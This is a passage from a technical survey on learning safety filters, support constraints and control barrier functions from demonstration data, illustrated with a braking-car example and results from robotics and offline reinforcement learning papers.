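Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. A one-legged hopper had to reach a target position, a lunar lander had to land on a given pad, and an insulin controller had to keep a patient's blood glucose near a target. The hopper dataset had 8.5 million transitions and the lander dataset had 1.65 million, both collected from experts with random noise added to their actions. The glucose dataset had one million transitions from a standard feedback controller.

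In each task, a planner sampled 1,024 or 8,000 random actions at every step and used a learned model of the dynamics to pick the best one that met a constraint. The constraint limited G, −log P, or the disagreement among five learned dynamics models. Across five random seeds per task, the planner rarely succeeded without a constraint, did better with a limit on −log P or disagreement, and performed best in all three tasks with a limit on G.

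When the threshold was loose, the hopper exploited errors in the learned dynamics and fell over. When the threshold was very strict, the hopper stood still, which kept it within the data but did not get it to the target. With a threshold in between, it hopped to the target.

Two details of the experimental design favor the Lyapunov density model. The planner looked only one step ahead, so the plain density limit could not benefit from a longer plan. For the hopper and the lander, the researchers also set the density by hand to a very low value wherever a run had ended early, which in these tasks meant a fall or a crash, but the plain density limit used the uncorrected density. Part of the Lyapunov density model's advantage may therefore come from this added information about where runs failed.

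### Staying in the data is safe only if the data are

The theorem guarantees that the agent can stay in well-covered parts of the data, not that it will avoid crashes. If the recordings come from crash tests in which drivers hit a foam wall at 10 m/s, driving into the wall has a high density and a low G, so an agent that hits the wall satisfies the theorem. Kang and colleagues count failures in their experiments as a sign that the agent has left the data, but only because their data lie mostly in states without failures.

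The missing condition is that every pair that starts in a failure state has a density below c. The invariant set for threshold c then contains no failure, and the induction proof from the previous section applies. Unviable states can still be common in the data, as in the earlier example of a log that stops 8 meters from the wall. Every continuation from there ends in a collision, where the density is low, so G is high for the pairs that lead to that state. If the dynamics and density are exact, engineers only have to make sure that failures themselves are rare in the data, because the recursion finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. If they are learned, their errors carry over into G and weaken the guarantee.

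Later work does not always distinguish the two guarantees. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) extends G to random dynamics by averaging over the next state, and presents the density condition as a formal definition of safety. This definition is justified only if failures are rare enough in the data.

### Filters that work from camera images

Some failures are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. Nakamura and colleagues use the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of candy. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, the candy will spill whatever the arm does next, even though none has fallen out yet. It would be very hard to write down the candy's dynamics, or a formula for how far it is from spilling.

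Their method learns both. A world model is a neural network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state for any action. A classifier trained on images labeled safe or unsafe replaces l, and the recursion runs on futures simulated inside the world model. In their tests, the filter identified safe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, and reduced an imitation-trained policy's failures by 63.6%. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking robot, where the filter sends velocity commands to a lower-level controller.

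These filters learn from failures and random behavior as well as from successful runs, so their data are not trusted demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues say that, even with such data, a perfectly computed V would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. Seo and colleagues give an example of a failure outside the training data, in which a simulated car has to avoid a rectangle that no training run entered. When the world model simulates driving into the rectangle, it predicts that the car will jump to a safe place on the next step, so the recursion assigns a high value to driving into it.

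The remedy, called UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Five or ten small networks, all trained on the same data, each predict the next latent state, and they tend to disagree more where data are scarce. If u is their disagreement and ε a threshold, UNISafe replaces l with the smaller of l and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant, so the new value is negative whenever u exceeds ε. The recursion then steers the robot away from known failures, from unfamiliar situations, and from states that make either unavoidable.

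Seo and colleagues choose ε using conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from examples held back from training. For the car, they took 500 held-back runs and found the level of disagreement that 95% of the steps in each run stayed below. They then set ε so that about 95% of these levels were at or below it. A new run of the same kind therefore has at least a 95% chance of staying within ε on at least 95% of its steps. This limits false alarms on familiar behavior, but not how often the filter misses an unfamiliar danger.

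### What safe data alone can teach a filter

For an agent with only trusted demonstrations, the most relevant tests are those with no failures in the training data. In one such test, Seo and colleagues trained on 1,000 runs that never entered the failure set. UNISafe classified 94% of states correctly, with safe and unsafe states weighted equally. When they replaced disagreement with the data density of the latent state, accuracy fell to 78%, because the world model's wrong predictions tend to be familiar latent states. Using the density of the latent state and action together gave 93%. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced UNISafe's accuracy from 94% to 71%.

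In another test, the 1,000 runs came from experts who knew the exact viability kernel, acted at random inside it, and took safe actions at its edge. Trained on these runs alone, a filter without the rule about unfamiliar states scored 50%, no better than chance, while UNISafe scored 84%. Adding ten random runs raised the scores to 79% and 93%, and with 500 random runs both filters reached 97%. But these experts went up to the edge of the kernel. If demonstrators always keep a wide margin, the states near the edge are unfamiliar too, and UNISafe will forbid many that are safe.

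A filter trained only on successful runs helped less with a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Without a filter, the arm's policy failed in 41% of 1,000 trials. The filter trained on successes reduced this to 28%, and UNISafe, which was trained on both successes and failures, reduced it to 20%. When the blocks also varied in size, weight and friction, the failure rate was 52% without a filter, 46% with the filter trained on successes, and 22% with UNISafe. In the standard version of the task, UNISafe overrode 38% of the policy's actions and left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1% without a filter.

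Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded runs in which a real robot arm had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with a filter that accounted only for the labeled failures. They state that their method does not formally guarantee safety and assumes the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

### When the predictors agree and are wrong

Several networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a slippery zone in a simulated car's path. The zone made the car go 1.5 times as fast as in any training run, but the disagreement among the networks stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

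Cao and Bansal measure the error directly instead. After every step, their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one computed from the new camera image. It derives a radius around the next prediction from recent errors and uses the lowest V within that radius. For the braking car, suppose the model predicts that the next state will be 10 m/s at 10.5 meters, but recent predictions have been off by up to a meter. The lowest V is −0.5, at 9.5 meters, so the filter brakes. If the predictions had been accurate to 10 centimeters, the filter would have let the car roll.

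They tested the method on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. In 480 runs, they compared four filters on replays of successful and failed throws. Every filter prevented many of the failures when the throws resembled the training data. UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many when the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. When the camera images arrived ten steps (two thirds of a second) late, the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

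In a simulated task where the arm must not knock over a vase, UNISafe had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model's timing or delayed its images. But it often stalled because it classified so many states as unfamiliar that its safety policy kept taking over. The new filter completed more trials but had somewhat more failures.

The theorem behind the new filter gives a fairly weak guarantee about prediction errors. With the settings used on the real robot, a ten-second run has 150 steps, and the theorem gives a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius on at most about 56% of them. The filter also responds to an error only after the step in which it occurs. If that step took the system out of the viability kernel, more caution afterwards can't bring it back.

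### How many safe actions a filter has to refuse

A filter can also be so cautious that the robot gets little done. This may be partly because the latent state lacks the information needed to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much this reduces the robot's performance in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*.

Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose the data hold 100 safe transitions, 40 of which share their cells with dangerous transitions. A filter that accepts no dangerous transition in the data has to refuse every cell that contains one, so it also refuses those 40 safe transitions. They use this argument to prove that such a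 filter must refuse at least the overlap, here 40% of the safe transitions, and that refusing only the cells that contain dangerous transitions achieves this minimum.

In the experiment, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in a random place. The block is visible in the camera images but does not affect the ball's measured position and speed. An action is labeled dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The experiment compared three filters that use these labels in different ways, each with its threshold set to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

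| What the safety labels train | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model itself, along with its usual training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate network that reads the images | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate network, these collision rates fell to 6% and 1%.

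The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap because they use the latent state directly, so their decisions can differ within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of cells lowered it to 84–86% for the finished world model and 37% for the separate network. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing latent states at the same resolution, but it is not a minimum on how many safe actions every filter must refuse. The results come from one maze and one world model.

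To find out why the designs differed, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that were identical except for the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the finished world model made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, because its latent state contained almost no information about the block. The filter with the separate network got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

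The filter on the finished world model still met its target of accepting about 2% of dangerous actions, because most of the danger came from the walls. But it accepted 15% of the actions that were dangerous only because of the block. Also, the 2% target applies to random actions like those in the data, and a planner heading for a goal may propose dangerous actions of a different kind.

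## Estimating which actions the data support

In a system with a handful of states and actions, engineers can list the demonstrated state-action pairs. A car's distance, speed and braking strength vary continuously, so no list is complete. If drivers in some state braked at 3.1 and 3.3 m/s², the log doesn't show whether they would also brake at 3.2, and the agent will probably never be in exactly that state. The agent therefore needs a support estimate, a learned rule for deciding whether the data support a state-action pair.

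The usual method is to fit a model of the demonstrator's action density and allow only actions whose density is above a threshold. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wu et al., 2022) defines the support in state s as the set of actions a with π_β(a|s) > ε, where π_β is the demonstrator's density and ε is the threshold. A density is a probability per unit of action, so its value depends on the units. For example, 0.2 per m/s² is the same density as 0.002 per cm/s². No single ε suits every system, so engineers have to choose one for each task.

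### Fitting the density

A poor model can make a fatal action look typical. Suppose half the drivers who approach a tree steer 10 degrees to the left, and the other half steer 10 degrees to the right. A normal distribution fitted to these angles has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Its density is 1.65 times higher for steering straight ahead than for either of those angles, so any density threshold that allows the drivers' actions also allows driving into the tree.

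Wu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that models each action using a hidden random variable and can represent separate clusters of actions. The VAE's exact density is too hard to compute, so they use a lower bound on the logarithm of that density. Compared with the exact density, the bound errs toward excluding actions. But if the VAE assigns too much density to an action that nobody took, the bound can also be too high.

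Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, avoid modeling densities in many dimensions. They train a classifier to tell pairs in safe demonstrations from pairs in a larger unlabeled dataset, and its output gives the ratio of the two densities, d_S/d_U. If a share η of the unlabeled data is safe and the rest has density d_N, then d_U = ηd_S + (1 − η)d_N, and therefore

d_N/d_S = (d_U/d_S − η) / (1 − η).

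With η = 0.5, a pair that is equally dense in the safe and unlabeled data is also equally dense in the unsafe data. A pair half as dense in the unlabeled data as in the safe data doesn't occur in the unsafe data at all. A threshold on d_S/d_U therefore separates safe from unsafe pairs as well as a threshold on d_S/d_N would. But the method needs unlabeled data that include unsafe behavior, as well as trusted data.

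Mao and colleagues use no density model and instead allow any action within a distance ε of a recorded one. They prove how many recorded actions in one state are enough for the allowed set to match the true support to within ε. If the demonstrator's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1 and the required confidence is 95%, their formula gives 106 samples for one action variable. For the seven joints of a robot arm, with distance measured by the joint that differs most, it gives about 24 billion. Fewer may be enough, but even perfectly spaced samples would require 5⁷ = 78,125, and a log of a continuous system usually contains one action per state.

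### Support limits that still favor common actions

SPOT, the method of Wu and colleagues, still favors common actions within the support. It trains the policy to minimize

−Q(s, a) − λ log π_β(a|s),

where Q is the estimated value of the action and λ sets the strength of the limit. In the earlier example of 99 drivers who brake gently and one who rolls on, the penalty for rolling on is larger by λ log 99, or about 4.6λ. The agent rolls on only if that is worth at least 4.6λ more, even if both actions are clearly in the support.

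*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the effect in a grid where a single zigzag path leads to the goal. In the million recorded steps, the correct move became rarer as the agent got closer to the goal. SPOT did well where the correct move was common but failed near the goal, where the wrong move was more common.

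Gao and colleagues instead apply a penalty of λ outside the support and none inside it. This makes errors near the threshold more serious, because a small error in the estimated density can switch the whole penalty on or off. They therefore replace the VAE with a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct actions from noise and fits complicated distributions better. On medium-quality data from a simulated one-legged hopper, their method scored 100.9 and SPOT scored 86.0, on a scale that measures reward rather than safety and sets an expert's score at 100.

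Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put support limits and frequency limits on one scale. Their best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a)/α) · π_β(a|s)^(λ/α),

where α sets how much the policy randomizes. At λ = 0 the demonstrator's frequencies drop out and only the support matters, because training uses only recorded actions. At λ = α the formula is the solution for a KL limit, and for much larger λ the policy approaches behavior cloning. Suppose the demonstrator takes an action 1% of the time and its value is 3α higher than that of the only alternative. The policy takes it 95% of the time at λ = 0, 17% at λ = α and 0.2% at λ = 2α. The method adjusts λ during training and raises it when the policy's actions become too rare in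 the data.

Similar methods are used for language models. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) uses a VAE to relax a KL limit into a support limit during fine-tuning.

### What an average limit leaves open

In its exact form, SPOT's limit requires log π_β(a|s) > log ε in every state. Wu and colleagues consider this impractical because a continuous system has infinitely many states, so they require only that the average of log π_β(a|s) over the states in the dataset exceed log ε. Han and colleagues do the same, and *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the typical policy limit as an average over dataset states.

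This gives up the safety guarantee. The induction proof requires a permitted action in every state the agent reaches, but a limit on the average doesn't constrain any single state. With ε = 0.01, an agent whose actions have density 1 in 99 states out of 100 may take an action with density 10⁻¹⁹⁹ in the remaining one. (A density of exactly zero would break the limit, but a VAE practically never outputs zero.) States where a wrong action is fatal, such as the last few meters before the wall, may make up far less than 1% of the data. The average also ignores states that the agent reaches but the demonstrator didn't. And since SPOT replaces the limit with a fixed-weight penalty, even the average can violate the limit.

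DexDICE applies the limit to every state-action pair that the policy reaches during a whole run, so the limit also rules out supported actions that lead to states without supported actions, as invariance requires. Within this limit, the policy imitates a second set of demonstrations, which perform better but are sometimes unsafe. Seo, Shyn and colleagues prove that a policy that satisfies the limit exactly will, with high probability, never visit the unsafe region. The trained policy satisfies it only approximately, because training multiplies the weight of supported pairs by e^λ, and at any finite λ the unsupported pairs in the better-performing demonstrations keep some weight.

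### Building the limit into the policy

Another way to avoid the average is to build a policy that can't produce unsupported actions. In *ReFORM*, Zhang and colleagues first train a decoder, a network that turns random noise from a ball of fixed radius into actions like the demonstrator's. A second network then learns which noise leads to the most reward. As long as the noise it chooses stays inside the ball, the decoder could have produced the resulting action as an imitation, in any state. In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) use the same construction and point out that a poorly trained decoder can output unsupported actions.

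The drivers who pass the tree on either side are a difficult case for this design. The decoder is continuous, so nearby noise values produce nearby steering angles. Because the ball of noise values has no gaps, the range of steering angles has no gaps either, and some noise values produce angles that send the car into the tree. An agent that draws its noise at random may rarely draw these values, but a network that searches for the most rewarding noise might find them.

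Within the support, the policy can still exploit errors in the value function. In a two-dimensional navigation task, Zhang, So and colleagues found that a policy of this kind concentrated on a false peak in the learned values, and the agents got stuck at a wall. When training also rewarded the policy for varying its actions, the value function improved and the agents got around the wall.

### Unsafe actions that pass

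A support estimate makes a false inclusion when it admits an unsafe action that the demonstrator would not take. Even rare false inclusions matter, because optimization tends to find them. If the estimate admits 0.1% of unsafe actions and a policy searches 1,000 independent unsafe candidates, the probability that it admits at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 8,000 candidates, the number that some of Kang and colleagues' planners sampled at every step, the probability is 99.97%. To keep the probability below 1% for 1,000 candidates, the estimate could admit only about one unsafe action in 100,000.

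Real candidates aren't independent, because similar actions tend to pass or fail together. This leaves fewer separate chances for an unsafe action to pass. But many policies learn by moving step by step toward actions with higher estimated values, which can lead them directly to an unsafe action that passes and looks rewarding.

A low error rate on the data doesn't solve this problem. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) gives a statistical guarantee on the share of unsafe data in a selection that passes a threshold, but not on the learned score behind the selection. The paper also bounds how much that share can grow under limited reweighting. If every weight is between 1/2 and 2, the odds of unsafe to safe data can at most quadruple, so a share of 1% can grow to about 4%. But a policy that puts all its weight on the most rewarding action can raise the share from 1% to 100%.

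### Safe actions that don't pass

False exclusion, which means refusing a supported action, can be just as dangerous. Suppose the estimate admits rolling to 10 meters from the wall but excludes full braking there because few drivers braked that hard. The admitted pairs then don't form an invariant set.

Pruning the estimated support would also remove the roll. The agent would be safe again but could no longer use a maneuver that drivers had performed safely. Pruning can't reliably correct a false inclusion, because no data show where the unsupported action leads.

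Whether an emergency action passes the threshold also depends on the type of density. SPOT uses the density of an action given the state, while the Lyapunov density model uses the joint density of state and action. If one recorded moment in 100,000 is an emergency, and every driver then brakes fully, full braking in an emergency has a probability of 1 given the state but a joint probability of 0.00001, so a joint threshold of 0.0001 excludes it. A threshold on the action given the state admits it if the model has learned from these few examples that drivers brake fully in emergencies.

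In a discrete system, engineers can treat a state-action pair as supported if it occurs in the data. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Supported Trust Region Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this method can only err by excluding pairs that are truly supported. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, measures how much the method misses. It estimates the probability that the demonstrator's next pair is new by dividing the number of pairs seen exactly once by the number of samples. The reasoning is that when one sample is removed from the data, its pair is missing from the rest only if it occurred once. If 50 pairs occur once in 10,000 samples, the estimate is 0.5%.

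At that rate, 1,000 further samples would contain about five new pairs. The estimate doesn't show which pairs are missing, and they may include emergency braking. It also assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive steps of a run are similar. It describes the demonstrator's behavior rather than the agent's. In continuous data, every pair is unique, so the estimate is 100% unless engineers first group similar pairs, in which case it depends on the size of the groups.

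### A safe set that shrank to nothing

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) tested how many demonstrations an agent needs to learn a safe set. Their method builds on the sampled safe set of Rosolia and Borrelli, but uses neural networks to estimate the set and the dynamics from images. The demonstrations included successful runs and deliberate collisions, and the agent kept learning from its own attempts.

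A simulated robot that had to steer around a block failed completely with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In a task with a narrow passage, it needed at least 50. In a third task, where the robot controlled its acceleration but couldn't observe its velocity, it learned no reliable policy from any number of demonstrations.

With too few demonstrations, the robot often missed the goal. Further training on these failed attempts shrank the safe set, so the robot explored less. After 50 updates, the safe set was practically empty and the robot stayed where it started. Doing nothing is safe for a robot at rest, but a car approaching a wall at 10 m/s must brake or steer to avoid hitting it.

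Quessy and colleagues improved the results by deleting the latest 25 attempts from the training data whenever recent performance was poor. The first robot then learned from as few as 25 demonstrations, and the robot in the third task learned to reach its goal with 125. But deleting those attempts keeps the safe set large by discarding evidence of failure. The comparison also measured how quickly the robots reached their goals, not how often they collided.

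More varied data also helped. The robot learned more slowly from 200 demonstrations by an automatic exploration method than from 200 by a hand-designed controller, but it had a larger safe set after 50 attempts.

### Error bounds for Lyapunov density models

A Lyapunov density model assigns each pair a number G, based on the lowest data density on the best path from there. A learned version contains errors from the density estimate and from its own training. In Proposition 8.2, Kang and colleagues bound the training error after K rounds:

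average |Ĝ_K − Ĝ*| ≤ R·ε_ls/(1 − γ) + γ^K · max |E − Ĝ*|.

The average is over the data distribution. E is the density model's estimate of −log P, and Ĝ* is the exact solution of the recursion for that E, with discount factor γ. In each round, a network fits the output of the recursion, and ε_ls is the largest average error among these fits. Training starts from E, so the last term measures the remaining distance to Ĝ*, which goes to zero as K grows.

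R is the recoverability, which Kang and colleagues define as the largest factor by which the data density can rise along any path. However, their proof requires a limit on how far the density can fall. An error at a rare pair hardly affects the average fit, but the recursion passes it back to the common pairs that lead there.

For example, one pair could make up 99.9% of the data and lead to a second pair, which makes up the other 0.1% and then repeats forever. The density never rises, so R = 1. If every fit gives the rare pair a G of 0 instead of 6.9, ε_ls is 0.007, and with γ = 0.9 the bound approaches 0.07. But the recursion carries the mistake to the common pair, so the average error is 6.2. The bound does hold if R is instead the probability of the pairs leading to a given pair divided by the probability of that pair. That makes R about 1,000 in this example and the bound 69, which is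 too large to be useful.

Proposition 8.5 turns the training error into a guarantee about density. If the agent's first pair has a Ĝ of at most −log c, and K is very large, then for every later step t there are actions that achieve

log P(s_t, a_t) ≥ γ^(−t) · [log c − R·ε_ls·e^(ε_p) / (c(1 − γ))] − ε_p.

Here ε_p is the largest error in the density model's log density. The error term contains 1/c because, in the worst case, the entire average error comes from a single pair with probability about c.

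The guarantee becomes vacuous when the guaranteed density is too small to rule anything out. Discounting alone can make it that small. With c = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and no errors, the guaranteed density is about 3 × 10⁻⁶ after 100 steps and 10⁻³⁰⁴ after 500. Fitting errors can make the guarantee vacuous from the start. With the same c and γ, R = 10, ε_ls = 0.001 and a perfect density model, the guaranteed density is below 10⁻⁴⁵ even at t = 0. The error term stays below 1 only if R·ε_ls is less than c(1 − γ), which is 0.0001 here.

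More data reduce ε_ls slowly. Kang and colleagues give a bound on it that has two parts. One part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of recorded steps, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as much data. The other part is the error that even the best available network would make, which more data don't reduce.

Kang and colleagues give a version without discounting for systems in which G and −log P become practically equal after a fixed number of steps. The guarantee of this version doesn't weaken over time.

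Proposition 8.5 applies only to discrete probabilities. For continuous systems, Kang and colleagues bound the volume of the region where Ĝ is badly wrong, but a small volume gives little protection when an optimizer tends to select points in that region.

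## Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

The error bounds for Lyapunov density models allow the estimate to be badly wrong in small regions. A guarantee for every state in a region, including those between recorded states, needs a limit on how quickly the relevant function can change. If a function is 0.1 at a recorded state and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, it can't be negative anywhere within 0.05 of that state.

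Researchers have used this argument to learn barrier functions from demonstrations. A barrier function h assigns each state a number that is nonnegative on a safe set and negative outside it, and a rule limits how fast h may fall.

### Nagumo's condition and the barrier inequality

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo worked out when a moving system can stay inside a set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translate his German paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Roughly, his theorem requires that from every point of the set, a very short move in the system's current direction ends in the set or extremely close to it. This is always true in the interior, so the condition only needs checking at the edge.

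According to *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the set of states with h ≥ 0 is invariant exactly when ḣ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes as the system moves.

For the braking car, we can take h = d − v²/10, the margin left after full braking. The distance falls by v per second and the speed by b, so

ḣ = −v + (v/5)·b = −v(1 − b/5).

At the edge of the viability kernel, a moving car has ḣ ≥ 0 only if it brakes fully (b = 5). If we used the distance d as h, ḣ would be −v, which is negative however hard the car brakes. The set of all collision-free states is therefore not invariant.

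The theorem also requires the gradient of h to be nonzero on the edge. Without this requirement, h = d³ would pass the test, because its rate of change, −3d²v, is zero at the wall even when the car hits it at 10 m/s.

As *Using Dynamic Safety Margins as Control Barrier Functions* (2024) points out, a condition that applies only on the edge is hard to implement. If the controller acts ten times a second, the car is almost never exactly on the edge when it acts, and can cross the edge between two steps. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere would solve this, but would force the car to brake fully even hundreds of meters from the wall.

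The barrier inequality is a compromise:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the edge quickly while it is far away, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer. If α(h) = h, with time in seconds, h can't fall faster than exponential decay, so h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−t), which never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues give the general theorem, which says that any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set. Conversely, if some controller can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, h satisfies the inequality for some α.

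With α(h) = h, the inequality requires the car to brake with at least b = 5(1 − h/v). A car moving at 10 m/s can coast at 20 meters from the wall, but it must brake with at least 2.5 m/s² at 15 meters, at least 4 m/s² at 12 meters, and fully at 10 meters.

### Correcting an action as little as possible

A safety filter can use this inequality to correct any policy. We assume that the dynamics have the form ṡ = F(s) + G(s)a, so the action a has a linear effect on the motion. If the policy proposes a₀, the filter solves

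minimize ½‖a − a₀‖² subject to ∇h(s)·(F(s) + G(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)).

The left side of the constraint is ḣ. This optimization problem is a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic function under linear constraints, and computers solve small ones very quickly. For the car, the solution is the larger of the proposed and the required braking. At 15 meters and 10 m/s, the filter raises proposed braking of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves proposed braking of 3 m/s² unchanged.

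The corrected action doesn't have to appear in any demonstration. The filter needs the dynamics and a valid h, and if it has both, undemonstrated actions are as safe as demonstrated ones.

Ames and colleagues note that if the inequality can also be met outside the safe set, the filter brings the system back after a disturbance. The car's brakes aren't strong enough for that, since at 8 meters and 10 m/s, h is −2 and the inequality requires braking at 6 m/s². Limits on the actions can also make the original safe set too large to keep invariant. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) intersects the safe set with further sets to get a smaller inner set that the available actions can keep invariant.

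### From recorded states to the states between them

For the car, we could write h down. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn it from recorded state-action pairs for systems whose dynamics are known and have the linear form above. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a ball of radius ε around every recorded state. The balls together form the region in which h has to work, and they must not contain any failures.
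2. Surround this region with a thin layer, let a computer pick sample states in the layer, and label them unsafe. Nobody has to visit these states, and many of them may be harmless.
3. Find a smooth function h that satisfies three inequalities at the samples.

The first inequality is h ≥ γ_safe at recorded states that are far enough from the layer. The second is h ≤ −γ_unsafe at the samples in the layer. The third is the barrier inequality with something to spare: at every recorded pair (sᵢ, aᵢ),

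∇h(sᵢ)·(F(sᵢ) + G(sᵢ)aᵢ) + α(h(sᵢ)) ≥ γ_dyn.

The three positive numbers γ are the slack, which is what extends the guarantee to states that nobody recorded. Let q(s) be the left side of the third inequality at a nearby state s, with the recorded action aᵢ held fixed. If q changes by at most L per unit of distance (its Lipschitz constant), then everywhere in the ball

q(s) ≥ γ_dyn − L·ε.

This is nonnegative if ε ≤ γ_dyn/L, so the action recorded at the center of the ball satisfies the barrier inequality throughout the ball. The same argument, with the Lipschitz constant of h, shows that h is negative in the whole layer and nonnegative around the recorded states labeled safe. In each case, the argument holds if the distance to the nearest sample is at most the slack divided by the Lipschitz constant.

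Together, these facts prove that the set where h ≥ 0 lies inside the balls and contains no failures, and that every state in it has an action that satisfies the barrier inequality. Without the layer, h could also be positive farther out, where no recorded action supports the inequality.

The slack has to come from the demonstrator's behavior. Robey and colleagues conclude that experts should show how to move away from danger. With h = d − v²/10, ḣ is zero at the edge even under full braking, so there is no slack. With h = d − v²/8, full braking at 10 m/s gives ḣ = 2.5, but the certified set at that speed begins 12.5 meters from the wall instead of 10. If the recorded drivers never braked harder than 4 m/s², the slack at that edge is zero again, and the certified set has to begin even farther from the wall.

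### The number of recordings needed

If the slack is 0.1 and the Lipschitz constant is 2, every state in the region has to be within 0.05 of a sample. In the maximum norm, which measures distance by the variable that differs most, a ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1. Covering a unit cube in d dimensions therefore takes 10^d samples.

A system with two state variables needs 100 samples. One with six needs a million, which would take about 28 hours to record at ten samples a second if no two samples overlap. One with twelve needs 10¹², which would take more than 3,000 years. Halving the slack raises the number to 20^d, so the six-variable system would need 64 million. Multiplying h by ten doesn't help, because it increases the slack and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor.

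Robey and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth, but point out that demonstrations concentrate on a small part of the state space. The recorded states always cover their own balls, so a short log certifies a smaller region. A region that is too thin, however, can't be certified. With a slack of 0.1 on both sides and a Lipschitz constant of 2, h cannot fall from 0.1 to −0.1 over a distance shorter than 0.1. Around a single straight run, the layer begins only 0.05 away, and its samples leave no gap of more than 0.05. Every recorded state is then too close to an unsafe sample for h to satisfy both labels. The demonstrator therefore has to record many runs that vary slightly in every state variable.

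Robey and colleagues report checking every condition for only one system, which has two state variables. The recorded paths were circles, with extra samples on either side, and every state in the region was within about 0.017 of a sample. The balls around the samples filled a ring between radii of about 0.13 and 0.47. The certified set was a ring between 0.23 and 0.40, with about half the area. The true safe region was far larger and contained every state with both coordinates at most 1. In simulation, even runs that started well outside the balls, where the theorem gives no guarantee, moved into the certified ring.

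Robey and colleagues also trained a neural network on a six-variable problem in which two simulated aircraft must not collide. The demonstrations came from an automatic controller in one test and from people playing a video game in another. Both learned functions prevented collisions from every starting position tested. But the theorem applies only if the Lipschitz constants are correct, and computing such a constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The barrier inequality also contains the network's gradient, and the only general method they know for finding the gradient's Lipschitz constant is to estimate it from samples, which can miss the place where the gradient changes fastest.

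In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) extend the theorem to imperfect models and camera images. They assume a known limit on each error and tighten the barrier inequality to allow for its worst effect. For example, if the car's deceleration may be 0.5 m/s² weaker than expected, then at 10 m/s the margin d − v²/10 can shrink by 1 meter per second even under full braking. With α(h) = h, the inequality then fails at this speed when the car is less than 11 meters from the wall, so the engineer needs a different h with a smaller safe set.

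Lindemann and colleagues also replace the artificial layer with recorded states at the edge of the data. They pick states that are among the nearest neighbors of few other recorded states, and label them unsafe even though the expert was safe there. Their algorithm then checks whether the conditions hold "satisfactorily", because they expect that meeting every condition may be impossible in practice.

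### Learning a barrier function from safe images

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn from camera images of safe behavior without being given a model of the dynamics. Like Nakamura and colleagues, they learn a latent state and its dynamics, but they train the barrier function only on safe recordings, which must contain no unviable states.

To obtain unsafe examples, the researchers train a behavior-cloning model and select actions to which it assigns low probability. The learned dynamics model predicts the state one step after each action, and h is trained to be negative at that state. This treats unfamiliar states as dangerous. If a driver always brakes gently, one step of hard braking produces an "unsafe" example, even though the car is then slower and safer than it was in the recording.

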